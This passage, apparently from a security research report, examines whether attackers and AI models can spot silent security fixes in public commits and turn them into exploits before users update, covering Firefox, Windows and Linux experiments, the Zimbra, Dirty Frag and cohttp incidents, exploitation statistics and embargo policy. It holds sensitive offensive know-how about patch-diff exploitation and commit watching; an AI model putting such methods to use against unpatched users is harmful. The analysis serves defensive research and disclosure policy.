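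| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Microsoft, by issuing updates | Claude Mythos Preview | Exploits for 8 of 21 flaws |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | GLM 5.3 | GLM 5.3 | Attacks on all six versions |
| Ament and colleagues, Chrome | GLM 5.3 | GLM 5.3 | No successful attack |

### Two commits a day

Mozilla develops Firefox in a public repository. Barth and colleagues asked whether an attacker could find security fixes there in time to use them.

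At first, security fixes were easy to identify. Each commit's description linked to a bug report, and Mozilla blocked public access to reports about security bugs, so a link to a blocked report revealed that the commit was a security fix. An attacker could have used these links to find unreleased security fixes on 260 of 300 days during the development of Firefox 3.

Mozilla responded by making the descriptions less informative. The researchers then trained a model on other details recorded with each commit, such as its author, and used it to choose which commits an attacker should read first. They assumed the attacker would read at most two a day. Over eight months, this would have added five months to the total time the attacker knew of a flaw that users had no fix for.

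That is a small amount of work. Two commits a day adds up to fewer than 500 over eight months. If each took 15 minutes, the invented figure from the previous section, the attacker would spend half an hour a day.

Exposure time is a different measure from the F1 scores in the benchmark studies. A defender needs to learn of most of the fixes that affect it, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw at a time, so a detector that misses most fixes can still be useful for attacks. In the invented project from the first section, a detector with the best code-only results from Loose and colleagues would raise about 54 alerts a year, four of them for real fixes. If each of those four fixes waited three weeks for a release, and the waits did not overlap, the attacker would know of an unpatched flaw for 12 weeks of the year.

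Barth and colleagues' figure of five months is the time during which an attacker could have known about a flaw, if the attacker recognised each security fix on reading it. They did not build exploits, and some of the flaws may have been too hard to exploit before the release came out. The figure also depends on how long fixes waited for a release, and Firefox now ships updates every week.

Their method is still relevant because it used information that code-only detectors ignore. Even if the commit message is neutral, the public record shows who wrote the commit. Chen and colleagues at Veracode later used the developer's username as well. Tests that give a model only the diff may therefore underestimate what an attacker could notice from the full public record.

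Mozilla now tells developers not to mention security in the message or contents of a security fix, and to leave out the detailed explanation it encourages for other commits. They must also hold back any test for the flaw, which often shows how to trigger it, until a release with the fix has been available for at least four weeks. These rules make the fix harder to notice and the flaw harder to exploit. But Barth and colleagues had concluded that hiding more details around a commit was unlikely to stop the leak, and argued for keeping the fix itself secret until release.

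### Exploiting a fix that is already known

Brumley and colleagues started from Microsoft's updates, so they did not have to search for security fixes among ordinary changes. Their tool compared a program before and after an update and automatically produced exploits for five Microsoft programs. They acknowledged that it might not work in every case, but argued that defenders should assume attackers could also generate exploits from updates automatically.

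For years afterwards, this kind of work still usually took an expert. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. They wanted to know how much language models had changed this for N-days, which are public flaws that some users have not yet patched.

Their Firefox test used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Mozilla had shipped 15 of them in Firefox 148 in February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 in March. For each fix, the model received the diff, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the advisory. The team also removed the developers' test from the diff, which makes the setting more realistic because Mozilla holds those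 tests back.

The model first had to show that it had found the flaw and could trigger it, by crashing the old version of the engine in a way that did not crash the fixed one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach.

| Model | Flaws it could trigger, of 18 | Flaws it could exploit, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
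| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |

Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered its first flaw in about 12 minutes and had its first exploit in just under an hour. It had all eight exploits in about 12 hours. The median fix in the sample had been public for 19 days before its release, so a model that started on the day of the commit would usually have finished more than two weeks before the release.

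A single attempt would often take longer than these times, or fail. The model had three attempts at each flaw, and the researchers counted the fastest success. They then had it start from that successful crash and make three attempts at an exploit, and again counted the fastest. When they gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts to trigger each flaw, it succeeded every time on only seven of the 18. But an attacker can also make several attempts and keep the best, so this affects the likely cost more than the conclusion that such attacks are possible.

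The test did not measure whether the model could spot security fixes among ordinary commits, because all 18 commits were security fixes and each came with a severity rating. A model could do equally well on this test and still flag thousands of harmless changes in a real repository. The 18-day lead that Xiao and colleagues calculate for the first exploit therefore assumes that the attacker identified the right commit as soon as Mozilla published it.

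Still, faster exploit development gives attackers more time to find a fix. When an exploit took a month to write, an attacker might have been too late even after noticing the fix immediately. If it takes half a day, an attacker could spend a week looking for a suitable fix and still have most of a 19-day gap left.

The target was also simpler than a real browser. The team ran the JavaScript engine on its own, which made the results easier to check but left out Firefox's other protections. An attacker who controls the engine in a real browser usually needs another flaw to reach the user's files, so most of the eight exploits would probably have been only the first part of an attack on a Firefox user.

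### Windows without the source code

The same team tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish this code, so the models worked from the compiled programs before and after each update, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisory.

Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws. It built complete exploits for eight of them, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. An attacker would need to already have some access to the computer to use them.

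This test did not measure whether attackers would notice a fix either, since Microsoft had already announced each flaw. The results mainly show that attackers can work backwards from a fix without a public repository. A vendor that keeps its code private can avoid revealing a flaw before the update ships, but attackers may then need only the update itself. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of relatively fast updating. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

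Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. A company that uses these ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be relying on an estimate of which flaws human experts would bother to exploit.

### An open-weight model against current Firefox

The Epoch experiment was closer to a real attack. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, so they used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords.

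The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, it had only the information that was public on the day of release. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

These were the newest versions, so a user who had installed every update would still have been vulnerable. Each version was released without some fixes that were already in the public code.

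The choice of model matters because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can monitor its use or withdraw access, though in this experiment no provider's safeguards intervened anyway. More capable models than GLM 5.3 were also available. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber abilities, at about the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, and six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

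### How the model chose its fixes

This experiment tested whether the model could notice security fixes only if the model selected them itself. In their summary, Ament and colleagues write that in one attempt the model "spotted" an upcoming fix for a memory bug, but they don't explain the selection in detail. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, a German article based on Epoch's full report, writes that the model was first told to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and then worked without help. According to the article, the model recognised which changes were relevant to security and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

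A Russian news article, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), also describes the model identifying and selecting the fixes by itself. Both articles draw on the same Epoch report, so neither independently confirms the other, but the summary by Ament and colleagues does not contradict them.

If that account is right, this is the best evidence so far that a current model can detect silent fixes. The commit messages were neutral, in line with Mozilla's rules. The fixes were also too recent for their advisories to be in the model's training data, whereas such leakage was a serious problem in the tests on old commits. GLM 5.3 also had access to much more than the diff, unlike the agents that Han and colleagues tested.

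The experiment is weaker evidence of how well the model detects security fixes. Ament and colleagues don't report how many fixes the model missed or how many ordinary commits it pursued by mistake, so we can't calculate its recall or false positive rate. The model could have missed nine out of ten fixes and still succeeded, as long as it could turn the tenth into an attack.

False alarms also matter less in this setting. A company that receives an alert has to ask someone to check it, whereas an agent that builds exploits can check a change itself by trying to trigger a flaw. If the change is harmless, the agent fails, loses some computing time and moves on. It can therefore succeed within 48 hours without the high precision that a monitoring service would need.

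Firefox is also an unusually good place to search for security fixes. Firefox 148 alone contained at least 15 in the JavaScript engine, so an attacker can be fairly sure that the public code contains a useful one at any time, and it is reasonable to tell a model to look for it. In a small project with two or three security fixes a year, there would usually be nothing to find, and the model would need to recognise that.

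Finally, the model could use all the public information, not just the code. It may have relied on the changed lines, who wrote the commits, gaps in the bug records, or some mixture of these, all of which an attacker could use too. Barth and colleagues showed that such details were informative in earlier versions of Firefox. The Epoch result therefore doesn't test code-only detection, and it doesn't conflict with the poor code-only scores that Loose and colleagues reported.

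### The unpublished flaw

In at least one attempt, the flaw that the model found through a public fix was not enough to reach the target file. The model managed to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked it. The model had to add several more stages to the attack, dealing with crashes and abandoning some approaches along the way.

According to Ament and colleagues, every attack on the latest versions combined a flaw from a public fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. Cornelißen adds that the model rediscovered this second flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

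So the experiment partly measured the ability to find unknown flaws, not just the ability to work back from a fix. It is unclear how large that part was. Ament and colleagues' wording suggests that the attacks on the older versions may not have needed the second flaw, but *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* reports that the model used it in every case. If the Russian article is right, none of the six attacks shows that public fixes alone would have been enough. Ament and colleagues ran the experiment, so their summary is the better source, but it doesn't specify how many versions count as "most recent".

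The second flaw also makes the six successes closer to a few related ones than to six independent ones. Once a model can find a way past the browser's protections, it can reuse it against every version that still contains the flaw. The versions came out about a week apart, so they probably shared some of their other missing fixes too. The attack worked reliably during those six weeks, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would work in another six.

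It is also unknown whether a similar attack would work on Firefox 159.0. According to Cornelißen, Epoch's researchers expect the repair to make such attacks much harder. The repair would not help if models can regularly find replacements for the second flaw. Repeating the experiment on later versions would show whether the model depended on one lucky discovery.

### What $1,000 pays for

The $1,000 covers the computing needed to attack one version once the preparation was done. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on model use for its Firefox research. Six attacks at $1,000 each account for about $6,000 of that, so well over 90% went on preparation and testing.

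An attacker starting from nothing would face some of those costs, but probably not all. Part of the money went towards a realistic offline copy of the information available on each release date, which researchers need to test past versions fairly. Somebody attacking the current version could use the internet instead. Because the preparation is mostly a one-time expense, the low figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the attack, but not of the first success.

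Neither figure includes the time people spent. The model may have needed no help during a run, but the researchers designed the setup and learned from their preliminary tests. Ament and colleagues describe their hypothetical attacker as unsophisticated, and it is unclear whether such a person could have prepared the experiment.

### The failure on Chrome

Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, but none succeeded. The method therefore does not work on every large open-source project whose fixes are public.

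But the published summary doesn't show which part of the task was too hard. The model may have been unable to pick out the security fixes in Chrome's code, found them but been unable to exploit them, or got into the browser but lacked a second flaw to reach the files. These possibilities have very different implications for detection. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers planned to release its weights in early November.

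A more informative experiment would score the model separately on noticing security fixes and on exploiting them. Researchers could ask the model to list the fixes it sees before it tries to exploit any, then compare the list with the advisories that appear later. They would then have a recall and a false positive rate for noticing, and a success rate for exploiting the fixes that the model correctly identified. They could also calculate how many days of warning the list could have given a defender.

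### From a laboratory exploit to an attack

All these experiments stop at a working exploit on a test machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attacker also has to find suitable victims, get the exploit to them and avoid being noticed. For the Epoch attack, people would have to visit the attacker's page while their browser was still vulnerable.

On average, each of the six Firefox versions was current for a little under a week. An attacker who started on release day and needed between 12 and 48 hours would have had roughly five or six days before the next version appeared. The attack might have kept working longer against people who were slow to update, or if the next version still lacked the fix. It would have stopped working sooner if Mozilla had released an urgent update.

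The right interval for judging an attack is the whole patch gap, from the public fix until the user installs it, because an exploit keeps working until then. For software that people update less often than a browser, that gap can last for months. The fix-to-advisory gap is much shorter. In Lim's trial, the average warning before a CVE appeared was two days, about as long as GLM 5.3's limit for a single attempt, so many attackers would finish too late if their opportunity ended when the advisory came out.

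## Signs that attackers watch public commits

In the experiments, researchers turned public fixes into exploits before most users could have installed an update. There is much less evidence that attackers do this in practice. In the best-documented case, from 2023, a hacking group attacked government email accounts after a fix had appeared on GitHub but before the advisory was published. In May 2026, an outsider read a public fix to the Linux kernel and published an exploit five days before the planned announcement. Nobody has shown that anyone used a machine-learning model to find the fix in either case. In a third incident, suspicious requests reached a developer's website ten minutes after a fix became public, but this may have been a coincidence.

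| Case | Fix public | What outsiders did | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbra email software, 2023 | 5 July | Attacks from 11 July | 13 July |
| Dirty Frag, Linux kernel, 2026 | 5 May | Exploit published on 7 May | Planned for 12 May |
| cohttp web library, 2026 | 14 August | Probes about ten minutes later | 20 August |

### Zimbra

Many organisations use Zimbra to run their own email servers. According to Google's *Zimbra 0-day used to target international government organizations*, attackers used an unknown flaw in it against a government organisation in Greece in June 2023. Zimbra put a fix on GitHub on 5 July. From 11 July, a group known as Winter Vivern used the flaw against government organisations in Moldova and Tunisia. Zimbra published an advisory on 13 July and released the official patch on 25 July.

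Google presents this as an example of attackers monitoring open-source repositories for fixes that users don't have yet. The timing is consistent with that, and Google linked the attacks to a known group, Winter Vivern, whereas nobody has linked the cohttp probes to one. But Google says only that some of the attackers "may have learned" of the flaw from GitHub. Winter Vivern had exploited this type of flaw in Zimbra before, and someone else had been using this one for weeks, so the group could have found it independently or heard about it some other way.

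Google also counts two later campaigns as following the public fix. One began only days before the 25 July patch, so probably after the advisory, and the other began in August. Only Winter Vivern's attacks clearly started between the fix and the advisory.

### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that together let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's developers at the end of April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, Kim also sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list. A maintainer committed the fix for one of the flaws to a public repository on 5 May. On 7 May, Kim gave Linux distributors the details under an embargo due to end on 12 May.

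The embargo lasted less than a day. After an outsider published an exploit, Kim released the full details with the distributors' agreement. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to a public security mailing list, SiCk (2026) described building an exploit from the public commit without access to Kim's work or knowledge of the embargo. James (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, welcomed the correction in a reply, *Re*, and saw it as a sign of how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

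This is the clearest recent example of an outsider recognising a fix before its advisory. The outsider recognised it at most two days after the commit and about a week after Kim sent the patches to the mailing list. *Re* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes a message in which Kim confirms the commit date SiCk gave.

The rest of the story is harder to check. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that nobody knew who had broken the embargo, while Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* named SiCk. SiCk had a reason to deny using leaked information, but the explanation is plausible because the code was public and others had noticed it.

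However, public hints could have led SiCk to the commit. Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, had publicly compared it to Copy Fail, a serious flaw disclosed in April. Copy Fail had already drawn attention to that part of the kernel, and the company that found it had said there were more flaws nearby. Detecting such a fix by screening every kernel commit without those hints would be much harder. SiCk doesn't mention using a model.

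SiCk published the exploit openly, credited the people who found and fixed the flaw, and apologised to Kim. The case therefore shows that outsiders read commits closely enough to build exploits from them, but it does not show that criminals or spies did so.

People disagreed about who had broken the embargo. SiCk told Open Source For You that "anyone can read code commits" and that an outsider can't break an agreement they never made. A Hacker News commenter argued that the kernel developers had broken the embargo themselves by publishing the fix. The distributors' embargo began two days after the code became public, so it could protect only Kim's explanation and exploit.

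The early discovery also led to the exposure of a second flaw, which the commit had not revealed. According to Help Net Security, the outsider's exploit covered one of the two flaws. Kim's full disclosure covered both, before the second had a patch. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu published patches and temporary protections by 8 May, but several other distributions were still working on theirs.

### The cohttp probes

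The most direct claim that automated systems watch public code comes from the case of cohttp, which OCaml programs use to handle web traffic. In August 2026, cohttp's maintainers fixed a path traversal flaw, which can let a visitor read files outside the folder a website is meant to share.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the maintainers, opened the fix as a public pull request so that more people could review it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the same kind of flaw, and concludes that automated tools are watching public repositories.

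The post is dated 22 August and says the release happened "today", but OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates the private report to 11 August, the pull request to 14 August, and the release and advisory to 20 August. If the ten-minute figure is right, the probes arrived on 14 August, six days before the advisory.

The flaw's CVE did not appear until 29 August, nine days after the advisory, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026).

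The main problem with Madhavapeddy's inference is that automated scanners constantly try path traversal probes on websites, whatever software the sites run. Bassill's *Path-based attacks against web servers* shows similar probes, some encoded to get past simple checks, in another site's logs from before the cohttp fix. Madhavapeddy writes that the probes had the "exact bug pattern", but doesn't reproduce them or say how often the site normally receives such requests.

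That normal rate matters because a probe could follow the pull request by chance. Suppose scanners sent probes of this kind at random times, averaging ten a day. The chance of at least one arriving in the ten minutes after the pull request would be about 7%. At 100 a day, it would be about 50%. (Both rates are invented.) There is also a selection effect, because maintainers have more reason to write about a matching probe that arrives just after they publish a fix than about seeing nothing unusual.

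Some details support Madhavapeddy. The maintainer's own website would be a sensible first target for someone who had just read the pull request, and Madhavapeddy probably knows the site's usual traffic well. But there is only one observer, and nobody has identified who sent the probes.

### Evidence that could settle the cohttp case

The site's logs from a few weeks before and after 14 August would help most. If probes with the same encoding arrived every day, the timing means little, but if they had never appeared before and several came within minutes of the pull request, coincidence would be unlikely. It would also help to know whether the same senders probed unrelated sites at the time, as a general scanner would, or only sites that used cohttp.

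Records from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, could show whether the probes Madhavapeddy saw in August 2026 were unusual. Security companies already collect this kind of data. For example, Bowes (2024), in *Whatchu looking for (starring SolarWinds Serv-U)*, analysed three months of path traversal attempts against a honeypot. Those attempts followed a public advisory, so they are not evidence that attackers watch commits.

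Even a confirmed link to the pull request would not show that a learned model was involved, because a simple program could search new pull requests for words such as "traversal" and send a standard set of probes. Madhavapeddy describes opening the pull request "quietly" but doesn't quote its text, so it is unclear whether a watcher would have needed to understand the code to spot the fix. The later release notes, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, openly described a security fix.

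When Madhavapeddy asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, to look for problems with how cohttp handled paths, it found several related flaws. Madhavapeddy's agent also produced a working exploit for a local server in under a minute. These results make a ten-minute response technically plausible. But the model had been told which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, so the test is weak evidence of whether it could pick the fix out of ordinary commits.

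The claim spread with little scrutiny. Willison (2026) quoted the ten-minute passage and asked how open-source projects should respond, without questioning the link. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) repeated the broader claim that an agent needs only a rumour of a flaw to find it. Two commenters on that post treated the automated watchers as an established fact.

### Attacks that follow an announcement

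Madhavapeddy also cites attacks on marimo and Langflow, two open-source tools for programmers. The first attempts came 9 hours after marimo's advisory and 20 hours after Langflow's. These cases show that attackers respond quickly to advisories, but they are not evidence that attackers watch commits, because the advisories had already publicly described the flaws.

A CVE description can make a vulnerability much easier to exploit. In an older experiment by Fang and colleagues that Madhavapeddy mentions, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had the description, but only 7% without it. A silent fix gives an attacker the changed code but no description.

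Two cases from July 2026 are closer to commit watching. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes how outsiders built exploits for flaws in Fastjson, a Java library, and WordPress, which runs many websites, before the original researchers had published their findings. In both cases, people already knew there was something to look for. The Fastjson researchers had mentioned publicly that a flaw existed, and PentesterLab compares the WordPress case to working backwards from a released patch.

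### Mean time to exploit

Individual cases can't show how common commit watching is, so some writers turn to industry statistics. Madhavapeddy cites one from the security company Mandiant. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports an estimated mean time to exploit a vulnerability of minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024.

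The average is negative because it includes zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. If attackers exploit five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 16 days after it, the mean is minus seven days, whether or not any of them looked at a commit.

The Zimbra flaw shows how the average can also hide real commit watching. The first known attacks were in June, at least 25 days before the official patch, so the flaw would count as a zero-day whether or not Winter Vivern later learned of it from GitHub.

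Kutscher discusses the figure in connection with spies who attack routers and other network equipment, much of which runs closed-source software. Mandiant also did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became a direct result of AI. The figure is therefore poor evidence that attackers were using models to turn open-source fixes into attacks that year, though they have had access to much better models since then.

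Different companies also get very different results. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that 70% of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data were zero-days, but notes that the dates of first attacks are often estimates. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the security company Flashpoint classed more than 80% of exploited flaws over four years as already disclosed. Flashpoint's latest average time to exploit, from public disclosure to the first observed attack, was 44 days. A figure like this depends heavily on which flaws a company tracks and which dates it uses.

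### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) from VulnCheck, another security company, lists 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the period, compared with 1.9% a year earlier.

The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that were exploited stayed near 1.4% as disclosures surged. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. If VulnCheck calculated the later share in the same way, it implies about 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025.

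The percentage also isn't the share of new flaws that attackers exploit, because many of the exploited flaws are old. The figures below come from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of CVE publication, or no CVE published | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
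| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The first row shrank, though one might expect it to grow if attackers were increasingly exploiting silent fixes. This is weak evidence against a large rise in such attacks. The row also includes zero-days, so a fall in those could hide an increase in attacks based on public fixes.

The median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the share of exploited flaws that were exploited before or within a month of publication hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell mostly because a smaller share of the exploited flaws were more than a year old.

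VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the CVE date as a rough guide to when defenders learn of a flaw. That date can come well after the advisory, as it did for cohttp. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said on Hacker News that GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE but now takes three or four weeks. An attack during that wait would count as happening before publication, even if the attacker had read about the flaw in the release notes.

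To test whether attackers watch commits, researchers would need the date each fix first became public. They could take exploited flaws in open-source software, match them to their fixes as Li and Paxson did, and check whether attacks tend to begin soon after the commit. They would have to leave out flaws that attackers were already using before the commit, such as the one in Zimbra.

VulnCheck also found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws that defenders and researchers had discovered with AI tools. That figure doesn't show whether attackers use AI to read fixes.

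Attackers seem to be using AI more. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new. Working backwards from a public fix isn't new either, so the rise could include such attacks, but the agency's overall assessment doesn't show how many.

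## Who gains from an early flag, and what can be done

An early alert helps defenders who can act on it within a day or two, but it may help attackers more when most users have no update to install. The most useful response is therefore to shorten the time between a public fix and an installed update. Keeping serious fixes private until release also helps, though it takes up volunteers' time and reduces testing. Limits on AI models offer less protection, because attackers can already use open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

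### The case for early alerts

A company that learns of a fix before the project releases it can protect itself by building the software from the latest code, switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking requests that try to reach it. These measures all require someone who understands the flaw, and the latest code may contain only part of the fix. Once a release is out, the company can install that instead. An early flag is therefore easiest to use between the release and the advisory, a wait that often lasts weeks.

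Detection also gets undisclosed fixes into vulnerability databases. Scanners that rely on these databases can't warn about a flaw that has no entry, so a company may keep running the vulnerable version for years. Dunlap's search led PyUp to add 55 projects to its database. Such entries are useful even when they are added late, and they carry less risk than a same-day alert because a fixed release is usually available by the time somebody searches old code.

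Supporters of detection can also argue that attackers will read public commits anyway. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) estimates that hundreds, and probably thousands, of researchers already look for security fixes this way, though it doesn't explain the estimate. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* measured what an attacker could gain without a model. Firefox received about 39 commits a day, and only about one in 114 fixed a vulnerability. Over an eight-month period, an attacker who read two random recent commits a day would still have added more than two months to the time users were exposed. The trained model roughly doubled that, to 148 days, so a detector still made a big difference.

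### The case against public alerts

A public alert tells attackers about the flaw at the same time as users. This can happen even without a model, as it did with Dirty Frag. Brad Spengler often links to Linux commits without comment, which usually means the commit fixes a vulnerability. According to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, one of these links led SiCk to the Dirty Frag fix. A website that posted a detector's alerts could draw attention to such fixes in many projects at once.

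Attackers can also act on an alert sooner than most users, because they can start from the diff while most users have to wait days or weeks for a release. An alert is much easier to justify after the release, when users can respond by updating.

False alarms also do harm, and most alerts from a code-only detector would be false at realistic ratios of fixes to ordinary commits. Chainguard's *The hardest fork* warns that a company that rushes to patch without careful review might install malware worse than the original flaw. Chainguard sells vetted open-source software, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is real. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes the strain on volunteers who already face record numbers of vulnerability reports and must check that each proposed repair works and breaks nothing else. False alerts would add to that work.

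Finally, a shared detector saves attackers effort by giving them a short list of commits to read instead of thousands. This probably matters most for less skilled attackers, since a well-funded spy agency could build its own.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

A common argument is that detection favours attackers because a defender has to catch and act on nearly every relevant fix, whereas an attacker needs only one. Suppose 20 fixes a year affect a company's software, and a detector finds 20% of them. If the company and an attacker both used the detector, each would learn of about four fixes. The company would miss about 16, while the attacker might need only one of the four.

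The table shows the attacker's chances if 44% of the fixes lead to a working exploit, which was Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on Firefox's JavaScript engine. The other numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each fix as independent.

| Fixes the attacker notices | Exploits that can reach the company | Chance of at least one usable attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 84% |
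| 20% | One in ten | 16% |
| All | One in ten | 60% |

The first row supports the argument, but the second shows how much depends on whether the attacker can reach the vulnerable code. A company may use a library without ever calling the faulty function, or run the library only on machines that outsiders can't connect to.

The argument also assumes that the attacker finds fixes the defender misses. If both use the same detector, they get the same alerts. A company that dealt with its four alerts in time would be safe from an attacker who relied on that detector, even though it missed the other 16 fixes. The company needs high recall only against attackers who have other ways of finding fixes, such as a better model.

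An attacker who misses fixes also has to read more commits. Barth and colleagues calculated that an attacker who overlooked one security fix every day would have to read 12 commits a day, instead of two, to gain about the same advantage. A model could easily handle the extra reading, which would be a lot for a person.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, suggests that attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders, because both have to work out which of a model's findings are real. For silent fixes, though, attackers may have the easier job. They can ignore any alert that their agent fails to exploit, but defenders can't safely do that, because the flaw may still be real.

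Defenders have one advantage, since they can find out which components they use and update them automatically. Many don't, as Log4Shell and the late Java upgrades in Hasan and colleagues' data showed. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies will usually find some that are late to update. The attacker's main advantage is therefore that defenders update slowly, and better detection alone would do little to change that.

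### Vaguer messages and private fixes

Projects such as Mozilla and Apache keep the commit messages for security fixes neutral. This has almost no drawbacks, apart from making the changes harder for honest readers to understand, but other details still reveal which changes are security fixes.

Barth and colleagues tested what would happen if Mozilla hid those details as well. The patch author's name was the most useful clue, but removing it shortened the attacker's advantage by only eight days, averaged over attackers who read different amounts each day. Hiding authors' names would also have broken Mozilla's agreement with its developers.

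They instead recommended keeping security fixes secret until release. Developers would put each fix in a private branch, a separate line of the code open only to trusted testers, and merge it into the public code on the day users received the update. The main drawback is less testing, because the many people who run Firefox's daily test versions and report crashes would no longer try the fix before everyone else got it. A larger group of trusted testers would catch more problems but would be easier for an attacker to join.

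Secrecy also ends at release, because many open-source licences require the project to publish the code. An attacker can then study the fix while users are still updating. Barth and colleagues therefore also recommended getting updates to users as quickly as possible.

The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, follow a similar plan for high and critical vulnerabilities. They work on fixes in a private branch and merge them at most 48 hours before release. They warn Linux distributors no more than seven days ahead. Attackers therefore have up to two days to notice a fix before the release, though the fastest successful attack in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment took only about 12 hours.

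### Whether embargoes still work

curl's *Reporting vulnerabilities* set out an earlier rule that nobody should publish anything about a vulnerability before the formal announcement. The developers now ask people to report low and medium vulnerabilities in the public bug tracker, and they fix them in the open like other bugs. Nobody needs a detector to find these fixes, because the bug report describes the problem.

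In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) praises the change and encourages other projects to make similar ones. During an embargo, developers lose their usual tests and reviews and have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Large companies employ teams for this work, but many open-source developers are unpaid volunteers. Reports of new flaws are also arriving much faster than before. Bressers accepts that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers, and describes the expected benefits of the change as speculation.

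Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the XML library libxml2, went further. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that he would make every security report public on arrival and fix the flaw when he had time. That spares the maintainer the deadlines, but it leaves users exposed to publicly known flaws with no set date for a fix.

Madhavapeddy doubts embargoes for a different reason. A modern agent may need only a rough idea of where to look to find a flaw, as in Madhavapeddy's own test on cohttp, so keeping the details secret may not make users safer.

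The test is good evidence that a hint can be enough, but it doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because Madhavapeddy had read the private report. An embargo is meant to keep such hints from outsiders. If a hint is now so valuable, that is a reason to keep the fix private as well, as Barth and colleagues recommended. The suspicious requests to Madhavapeddy's website, whatever their cause, came after the fix was public.

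A better reason for doubt is that someone else may find the same flaw independently. The person who reported the cohttp flaw found it with Claude Fable, and others could run the same model on the same code. Valsorda argues more generally that attackers don't need to read a disclosure if their own models can find the flaw. Independent discovery becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts.

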